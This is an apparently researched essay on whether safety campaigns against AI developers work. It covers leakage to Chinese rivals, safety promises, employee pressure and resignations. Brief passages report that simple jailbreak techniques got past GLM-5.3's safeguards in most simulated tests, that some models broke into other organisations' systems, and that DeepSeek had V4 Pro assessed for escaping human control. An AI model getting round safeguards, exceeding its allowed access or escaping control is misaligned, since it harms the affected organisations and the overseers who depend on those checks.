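Restraint therefore backfires when L is greater than 1/r. When r is 1.5, the break-even point is two thirds. It moves a long way if the rivals are more careless:

| Rivals' risk per unit | Change in risk if they take over 20 of 100 units | If they take over 60 | If they take over 80 | Break-even leakage |
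|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80 | −40 | −20 | 100% |
| 1.5 | −70 | −10 | +20 | 67% |
| 2 | −60 | +20 | +60 | 50% |
| 3 | −40 | +80 | +140 | 33% |

Restraint does some good in every row if leakage is low enough, so anyone who says it is useless needs to estimate both numbers. Nobody has measured either, but there is some evidence about each.

### How much could Chinese developers take over?

A rival can take over only work it can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open model arrives. The research group Epoch AI gives an average gap of four months for early 2026 in *Open-weight models*, a collection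 of its findings.

The gap in hacking ability is wider. In October Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the earlier Zhipu and DeepSeek models it tested were four to seven months behind. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

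*How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

If every leading Western developer stopped for four weeks while Moonshot kept its pace, the gap on Raschka's measure would shrink from 93 days to 65, about what it was in early November. A three-month halt would close it. But if only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be well ahead of Moonshot, and most customers who wanted the best model would go to them. Suppose rivals took over 80 of Anthropic's 100 units, with 60 going to American developers about as careful as Anthropic and 20 to Chinese developers 1.5 times as risky. Total risk would fall by 10, whereas it would rise by 20 if all 80 went to the Chinese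 developers. Competition from China is therefore a much stronger argument against a joint Western halt than against a halt by one company.

Chinese developers also have less computing power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls hardware America's clearest advantage, though DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. A chip shortage limits how many customers Moonshot can serve, as it found in July, but not how many people can use Kimi, because American hosts with plenty of chips can run the model once its weights are public. Those hosts don't help Moonshot train Kimi's successor, so the shortage probably limits leakage in research more than in everyday use.

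### How much riskier are they?

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that the same amount of activity can be much riskier when a Chinese developer does it. Four weeks after Zhipu released the weights, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the model.

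For criminal hacking, then, r could easily be 3 or more, and leakage of even a third would cancel the benefit of restraint. There is much less reason to assume that Chinese developers are worse when it comes to laboratory accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models break into other organisations' systems. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents and not disclosed them, which would make r look smaller than it is.

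### Anthropic's case for stopping together

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors and called for a way to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company said a pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree "to stop under the same conditions" and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Dawn reported that Anthropic's conditions also included rules on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it.

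Anthropic conceded that one laboratory could pause immediately but argued that this "accomplishes much less" because "it would change who the front-runner is". It added that a badly coordinated slowdown might reduce safety if less cautious developers kept going.

This argument is sound when applied to a long halt in training. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because "much less" is more than zero, and the new front-runner would be OpenAI or Google. Whether that made the world less safe would depend on how careful those two companies are, which has little to do with China.

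Anthropic's call for a pause met with scepticism in China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its IPO three days before the call and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it. It also doubts that anyone could verify a pause. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly see an improvement in its algorithms.

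The claim that thousands of start-ups and open-source groups would escape any agreement goes too far, because very few of them could train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters. An agreement would have to cover perhaps a dozen companies in two countries, which would still be extremely hard to achieve.

In September Anthropic's chief executive went further. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps in a television interview, reported by 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Outside evaluators would first work inside a company and watch it train and run its models. Other companies would then accept evaluators too and, with the government present, agree on safety standards and perhaps on how often to release models. A company can take the first step alone, so campaigners can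 demand it without waiting for China.

### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American ones, a pause in America would leave them with less to copy. They can copy published methods, and American companies and security agencies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave some support to the accusation that Chinese models depend on distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site, describes two quiet months for Chinese models after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Chinese developers released small, fast models but no flagships, and many observers concluded that they had advanced by copying. Moonshot denied this, crediting K3's gains to its own changes to the model's architecture. On 24 October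 it released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers the clearest counterexample to the accusation.

K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence, because it is an upgrade of July's K3 and Moonshot could have used material from before the defences tightened. Two quiet months are also weak evidence for the other side. Copying probably explains part of the followers' speed, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

Even if copying explains most of Chinese developers' progress, a short pause by the leader would hardly slow them. A developer three months behind still has three months of the leader's progress to copy, and would run short of material only as it caught up. A permanent slowdown would affect followers more than a four-week pause would, though they would keep catching up in the meantime.

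Followers can also copy restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more protection first. It released them two weeks later, on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

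Zhipu may have had its own reasons, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that the extra protection achieved little. But a Chinese company had followed an American one in treating hacking ability as a reason to wait, without campaigners having to press for it in Beijing.

### Demands that hardly leak

The calculation so far assumes that a developer gives up activity. Many safety demands would have it do the same work more carefully, which leaves rivals little to take over. Suppose better monitoring cuts the risk from a developer's 100 units of activity by 10%, and the cost drives one unit to a rival that is 1.5 times as risky. The developer's remaining 99 units carry 89.1 units of risk and the rival adds 1.5, so total risk falls from 100 to 90.6. Monitoring would have to drive away about 17 of the 100 units before total risk rose.

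A modest safeguard seems unlikely to make customers switch to Chinese models, since price differences are much bigger than the cost of most safeguards. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. A customer who stays with Claude despite that difference will not leave over a filter that adds less than 1% to the cost of running it. Publishing a safety framework or letting in outside testers doesn't affect customers unless the testers find something alarming.

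Misuse filters are a partial exception, because the people they stop are the most determined to go elsewhere. A criminal whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.3, so nearly all such users may switch to another model. The filter still limits them to a model six or seven months behind the best. In that time, defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix software flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview.

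Leakage is therefore a weak objection to testing, monitoring and transparency, a moderate one to filters, and a serious one to long halts, especially halts that every Western developer joins.

### Promises and rules in China

Chinese developers have made safety promises too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu signed the same voluntary commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including one to publish a safety framework. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency.

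Leading Chinese AI companies have published little evidence that they keep their safety promises. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, and many of the 857 were probably minor releases that nobody would expect to have a safety report. Even so, the figure is a good reason to doubt that the companies' promises work without enforcement.

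Practice has improved since the count ended. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists recent steps by the four developers and by Tencent, the company behind WeChat:

| Developer | Recent step |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed |
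| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Carried out security reviews and released GLM-5.3's weights in stages |
| Tencent | Published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside tests of severe risks |

Thorbecke thinks the pressure came from the debate abroad and, increasingly, from within China. Beijing has kept a register of algorithms since 2022 and is planning a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. In September it published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, hacking by frontier models and loss of control.

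These rules and plans weaken the claim that nobody restrains Chinese developers, but they don't show that Beijing wants to slow down. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes the spread of AI a main strategy for growth, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent.

Beijing might reduce leakage for reasons of its own. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported that in July Beijing was considering whether to restrict overseas access to China's best open models, while Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that openness makes AI more secure. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that some analysts thought a change in regulation might be close. Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so Beijing had not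 imposed a general ban by then. A ban would do more to keep hacking tools out of criminals' hands than any demand a Western campaign could make of Moonshot.

### Whether going first helps a deal

Supporters of restraint also hope it would make an agreement with China easier. So far Beijing has heard Americans talk about slowing down but has seen them do little of it. In his September essay, Amodei called for Chinese cooperation, but he also wanted to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible" and supported export controls on chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering". *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, attributes the calls to a wish to keep American dominance and notes that the same companies were speeding up on every front. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making this complaint,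 but an American campaigner could make the same one.

Actual restraint would answer that complaint better than another essay. The history of arms control is somewhat encouraging. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 most of the world's major powers signed a treaty banning such weapons. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Rivals may also fail to reciprocate. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing, and he resumed 18 months later.

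A developer that slows down first also gives up something it could have traded. Outside evaluators avoid most of this problem because they slow the developer only a little and would give both countries practice in checking what happens inside a laboratory. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, China reported that they had agreed AI should stay under human control, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Neither government has said how it would check compliance.

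## Safety promises as a point of vulnerability

Western campaigners can do little to make Chinese developers keep their safety promises, but they have more influence over the leading American companies. These companies have published safety frameworks, signed commitments at the White House and in Seoul, and told staff, customers and investors that they take the dangers of AI seriously. They made many of these promises before anyone protested outside their offices, and campaigners can now cite them as evidence.

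### How a promise raises the cost of refusing

If an AI developer has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, campaigners only have to show that it skipped the tests. Without a promise, they have to persuade the public that it ought to run them. The Humane League had a similar advantage over Noble Foods, whose Happy Egg brand made the company's use of cages look hypocritical as well as cruel.

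A broken promise is also more newsworthy than a company behaving as everyone expected. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called his departure "all the more striking" because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity. Coverage like this matters, since King found that companies were most likely to give in to boycotts that drew heavy press attention.

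People who joined a company because of its promises have the most reason to feel betrayed if it breaks them. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Such people can easily find other jobs. Business customers seem to care less, since OpenAI grew after the Hugging Face break-in. But some people who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026 were rewarding Anthropic for standing by its principles.

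A promise therefore raises D, the disruption cost in Johnston's rule. It often also lowers C, because the company once judged the measure affordable and may already have paid for part of it. A promise does not lower C if keeping it turns out to be far more expensive than the company expected, as with Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause.

### Good reputations and silence

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, used data on boycotts to test whether a good name protects a company or attracts activists. Sharon Gilad, reviewing the study for Jotwell, explains that they called these possibilities a "halo" and a "liability". Companies that had announced socially responsible activities more often in the previous six months were more likely to face a boycott, and so were companies with better reputations.

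Gilad expected the result for reputation because activists like famous targets and reputation mostly reflects commercial success. The result for announcements troubled her more, since it implies that irresponsible companies attract less attention and have little reason to improve. She also offers a less troubling explanation, that the announcements are a poor guide to how companies behave and activists aren't misled by them. The study examines which companies activists target, so it can't show whether campaigns against well-regarded companies are more likely to succeed.

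In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists concentrate on the companies that have been most receptive to earlier challenges and those that have been most resistant. They tested this on 300 large companies over fifteen years. Their argument would help explain why Anthropic, which answers its critics at length, and OpenAI, which subpoenaed some of them, attract more hostility than Amazon does.

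Anthropic's reputation seems to have been an asset before it became a liability. When Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) noted that researchers who left AI companies with public warnings had mostly directed those warnings at OpenAI. By then, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, which gave its critics something concrete to criticize.

A company can also avoid accusations of hypocrisy by not publicising the good it does. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with strong environmental records. They searched company reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 for mentions of membership. The share of members that publicised it rose from 15% to 78%, but companies with a recent oil spill, environmental lawsuit or similar trouble were less likely to do so. The chip company Advanced Micro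 Devices belonged to the index for 14 years in a row and mentioned this in its sustainability reports except during two years when it faced a lawsuit over plans to build on environmentally sensitive land.

In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Carlos and Lewis warn activists that close monitoring can stifle the practices activists want to encourage. Companies copy what they see their rivals doing, so a developer that ran excellent safety tests in secret would put no pressure on other developers.

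### How well developers keep their word

Two groups of researchers have scored developers' promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report security flaws. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

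*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the promises in 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Public evidence that the company kept its promises | How much the framework promises |
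| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Middle score | Average of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of the 11 may protect their weights well without disclosing it, because security teams rarely publish their defences and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Others, such as Apple, were not mainly model developers. The 53% average is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many promises the companies kept. But it also includes things they would have done without any commitment.

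The largest developers scored higher than the rest. The top six scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development. Campaigners can't show that a company has broken such a promise, however closely they monitor it. But a developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Campaigners could demand that companies adopt these best practices, and a company would struggle to call a measure impractical when a competitor had already promised it.

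The Midas Project tracked a simpler promise. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more signed up later. The group's website, the Seoul Tracker, graded the signatories on what they had published. Several had published nothing by the deadline, and only 12 of the 20, or 60%, had published frameworks by late 2025. Food companies had kept a similar share of their cage-free pledges, 64%, by their 2025 deadlines, even though a framework costs far less than new barns.

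### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or else lose the equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. The story appeared in the same week that Jan Leike, who led a safety team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

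OpenAI had promised in its charter that its work would benefit all of humanity, and former employees were among the few people who could tell whether it was keeping that promise. Vox reported that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Within a day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that the clause allowing it should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

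Conceding cost OpenAI very little money because it gave up only a threat that it said it had never carried out. Refusing would have alarmed its employees, who received much of their pay in equity, and made hiring harder. The pressure came from a reporter with documents and a few former employees willing to talk, without an organised campaign.

OpenAI's embarrassment may also have changed a rival's behavior. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic had hidden similar clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. The post is hostile to Anthropic, but one of the company's co-founders did discuss the agreements in public. Demands that are easy to meet can evidently spread quickly in an industry with so few companies.

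### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised the White House that it would report publicly on the safety of its new models, and had made a similar promise in Seoul. It argued that the release was experimental and that the documentation would come later. It published a short model card, which summarises a model's abilities and test results, on 16 April and a fuller technical report at the end of the month.

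PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June. On 29 August, TIME reported that 60 British politicians from several parties had signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that tested each model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

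Google did not publicly agree to any of the three requests. The letter can't have prompted the report, which came out more than four months earlier. Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch in November 2025. The letter may have contributed to that, but so may the reporters who had criticised the delay in April.

The word "deployed" created the loophole. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. If Google had promised a report on the first day that anyone outside the company could use a model, it could not have excused the lack of a report by calling a widely available model an experiment.

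### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers argue that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to win investors, employees and political influence. They accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the company's safety branding.

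Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI. Tyler Johnston also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

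The center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found that a leaked draft of a federal bill Anthropic had written was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. But the draft would have overridden so much state law that he thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

Anthropic's answer was general. Ten days later, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. The company had given City AM much the same answer after Coxon's resignation, citing its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

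By early December, the statement had led to no visible concession. Amodei did propose federal oversight on 30 November, but he had been calling for a slower pace since September. The signers had urged the public to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they named no measure or deadline, so Anthropic had no specific demand to grant. The former OpenAI employees wanted one clause removed, and it was removed within a week.

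### Whether to punish a weak promise

Johnston had warned against this kind of campaign before he signed. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a forum post from late 2023, he criticised advertisements that attacked safety frameworks by quoting AI leaders who admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong. He thought frank warnings and inadequate frameworks were both better than nothing. If campaigners used them against the companies, he argued, leaders would speak less openly and companies would publish fewer policies. The public and lawmakers would also scrutinise the companies that admitted the danger and overlook those that denied it.

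Johnston gave an example from his old field. When the fried-chicken chain Popeyes promised better treatment of chickens, the charity Mercy For Animals publicly praised it, although Johnston thought there was probably still abuse in its supply chain. The praise showed competitors that campaigners would reward companies that led on animal welfare and target the others.

A little arithmetic shows when punishment would backfire. Suppose public criticism costs a company s if it promises nothing and w if it makes a weak promise. Keeping the promise costs c. If the company breaks it, which happens with probability q, it suffers extra criticism worth b. The company is better off making the promise when

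w + c + qb < s.

Let s be 3, c be 0.5, q be 20% and b be 10. If campaigners don't attack the weak promise, making it costs 2.5, so the company makes it. If they attack it enough to raise w to 1, the cost rises to 3.5 and the company stays silent. They can reverse this by attacking silence harder, for example by raising s to 4. In this formula, the more a broken promise hurts a company, the more useful the promise is to campaigners, but the less willing the company is to make it.

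Commenters on Johnston's post disagreed with him. One argued that the gap between the leaders' beliefs and their actions would shock the public more than the beliefs themselves. ControlAI, the group behind the advertisements, thought developers were already behaving badly by building ever more powerful models, so they had done nothing that deserved a reward. Another commenter doubted that campaigners could ever apply too much pressure and thought AI leaders would never go quiet, because that would let others control the debate.

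Johnston replied that extreme demands might make a moderate reform look acceptable, but that attacking the reform itself did not help it. In his experience, calling cage-free eggs a "scam" had only spread the myth that the switch to cage-free was meaningless, though evidence showed that it cut the hours hens spent suffering by nearly half. The second commenter changed his mind and retracted his comment.

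Events since then have lent some support to the comment, though its author retracted it. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) described company leaders warning the public that their own systems could endanger humanity, and raised the question of what they stood to gain. Lawyers have begun to quote such warnings in court, and the leaders still make them.

One interview suggests that Johnston's worry had some basis. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) recounts that a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and that Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and then called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". But Soares is a severe critic, and a few weeks later Anthropic's prospectus plainly warned investors about existential risks.

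Developers' safety promises have held up less well than their warnings. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their safety frameworks without clear justification. Critics may have had little to do with this, since Anthropic mainly blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause.

Other critics think weak promises deserve no credit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that Anthropic's policies always concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected present harms such as errors and fraud. In her view, the company dropped a "veneer of safety" when it changed its policy in February. Soares argues that a company that chooses to build such a dangerous technology must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that make it feel it has to. Wang and colleagues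 add that a voluntary commitment can give the impression of significant action when the company has changed nothing. The promise does harm if legislators believe that impression.

Mowshowitz takes the middle view that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. On that view, campaigners can respond differently to different promises. Praising a modest promise that a company keeps has little downside for them and may persuade a rival to match it. When a company weakens a promise or uses it to argue against a law, Johnston's reasons for restraint no longer apply, because he wanted campaigners to reward progress and punish its absence. This may be why he signed a statement against Anthropic, although the signers also turned a developer's warnings against it, a tactic he had objected to in 2023.

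California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they handle models they use internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes, so an official finding that it had violated its framework would probably hurt it more than the fine. The law still allows developers to word these frameworks vaguely.

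### Developers with no safety brand

A company that never claimed to be careful has less to lose. Amer and Bonardi, who study how companies respond to activists, note that firms whose reputations are at serious risk tend to address the issues activists raise, while other firms have less incentive to do so.

The behaviour of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, fits this. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline, and the final version appeared in August. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies complained, and xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release, compared with 22 days for Google. Also in July, Meta, which had no safety brand either, openly refused to sign the European Union's code of practice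 for AI developers.

These companies may also employ fewer people whom a broken promise would offend. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts the employees who had signed a call to ban superintelligence development until scientists agreed that it was safe: six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI, and none at Meta or xAI. The numbers are tiny, and 62 Meta employees signed the much milder "Pacing the Frontier" statement the next year, so Meta does have some employees who care about safety.

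Even so, Meta and xAI have both made safety promises. Meta signed the White House commitments and scored at least 60% on them, and xAI was one of the 16 companies that signed commitments in Seoul. Campaigners could build on these by asking each company for one more promise with a date that can be checked, such as publishing a safety report on the day of every major release. A food company that has never marketed itself as kind to animals can still agree to go cage-free, and The Humane League usually begins by asking for a date.

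## Employees, lawmakers and courts as audiences for a campaign

A developer that breaks a safety promise suffers only if people it depends on object, and its customers have mostly not objected. Its employees, the lawmakers who decide what it may build, and the courts can hurt it more. In the 1980s, German activists showed that a campaign can change an industry without winning over its customers.

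### What protest did to German drug companies

*From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) followed six drug companies from 1980 to 1990, using newspaper archives, company documents and interviews with 18 participants. The activists came from the Green Party, churches and women's groups, and opposed using genetic engineering to make medicines such as insulin.

By most measures the campaign failed. Patients accepted genetically engineered drugs from abroad, the companies' main shareholders rebuffed the activists, and a 1990 law allowed many of the practices they opposed. No executives or scientists took up their cause.

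The protests against biotechnology in Germany embarrassed the people inside the companies who were promoting it. Some scientists came back from American laboratories and refused to work on biotechnology in Germany. Others didn't tell their children what they did, because teachers would criticise them. Executives in other divisions, such as chemicals, could cite the public hostility when they competed with biotechnology for money.

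Protest also made the investments riskier. Residents and Green politicians used building and environmental rules to delay new plants. Approval took a few months for Boehringer Mannheim in Bavaria and at least four years for Hoechst in Frankfurt. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30%, while exceeding the development budget by 50% cut it by only 10%.

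| Company | Business | Local opposition | What it did about biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Chemicals and drugs | Strong | Decided in 1988 to put new investment abroad |
| Bayer | Chemicals and drugs | Strong | Set up production in California in 1988 |
| BASF | Mostly chemicals | Moderate | Put its main future research centre near Boston |
| Schering | Chemicals and drugs, later only drugs | Strong | Held back, then bought two American companies in 1990 |
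| Boehringer Mannheim | Drugs | Weak | Expanded in Germany and launched products |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Drugs | Weak | Expanded in Germany and launched products |

Weber and colleagues argue that the specialist drug companies saw biotechnology as their future and compared biotechnology projects only with each other. Hoechst compared them with chemical products that would make money within three years. But the two Boehringer companies also faced little local protest, so six cases can't show whether that or specialisation mattered more. Schering is the best evidence for specialisation, since it stayed in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and invested only after new managers began selling its chemical businesses.

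Luders's scheme treats a company as a single decision-maker. Weber and colleagues, who studied protests against biotechnology at German drug companies, treat a company as a set of rival coalitions, so a protest can change what it does even if its leaders never decide to concede. On their account, OpenAI and Anthropic should be hard to move because they have no equivalent of a drug company's chemical division, which competes with biotechnology for investment. Google, Meta and Amazon do have other businesses that compete with AI for investment. Much of the German biotechnology work also moved abroad instead of stopping.

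### Why scarce researchers have bargaining power

Many scientists at AI developers agree with the companies' critics, a weakness the German companies did not have. Few people know how to train the largest models, and rivals compete to hire them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

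If 5% of a developer's researchers left and its progress slowed in proportion, a year's work would take nearly three weeks longer. The company would lose roughly the same amount of time by monitoring a quarter of its computing, so a credible threat by that many researchers to leave might be enough to persuade it to do the monitoring. The delay would be longer if the researchers who left were the hardest to replace, and shorter if the company hired substitutes quickly.

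The clearest case of staff influence concerns political funding. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI rules, and some researchers openly criticised it. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that employees' own donations went against Brockman's side. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal messages.

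Around the end of September, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the super PAC a second $25 million, according to Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. That sum was about 80% of what the super PAC had on hand at the end of June.

OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company to work with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology drove its policy, and executives were also responding to a political backlash. Employees can claim some of the credit for OpenAI's support of the bills, but probably not all of it.

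Employees' influence has limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. If the allegation is true, the firings were ordinary discipline, but they may still make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders. Staff influence also annoys some officials. One source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington.

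### Resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned on 8 September. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), which summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of leading developers, reports that he had become frightened of the models he would train next and feared that people would lose control of the research.

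Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, support from key staff still at the company set this resignation apart from earlier ones.

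In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that a fairly ordinary resignation set off widespread alarm because the Hugging Face break-in and AI's recent scientific results had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. Campaigners can't choose when an accident happens, but they can have a specific demand ready for the week after one.

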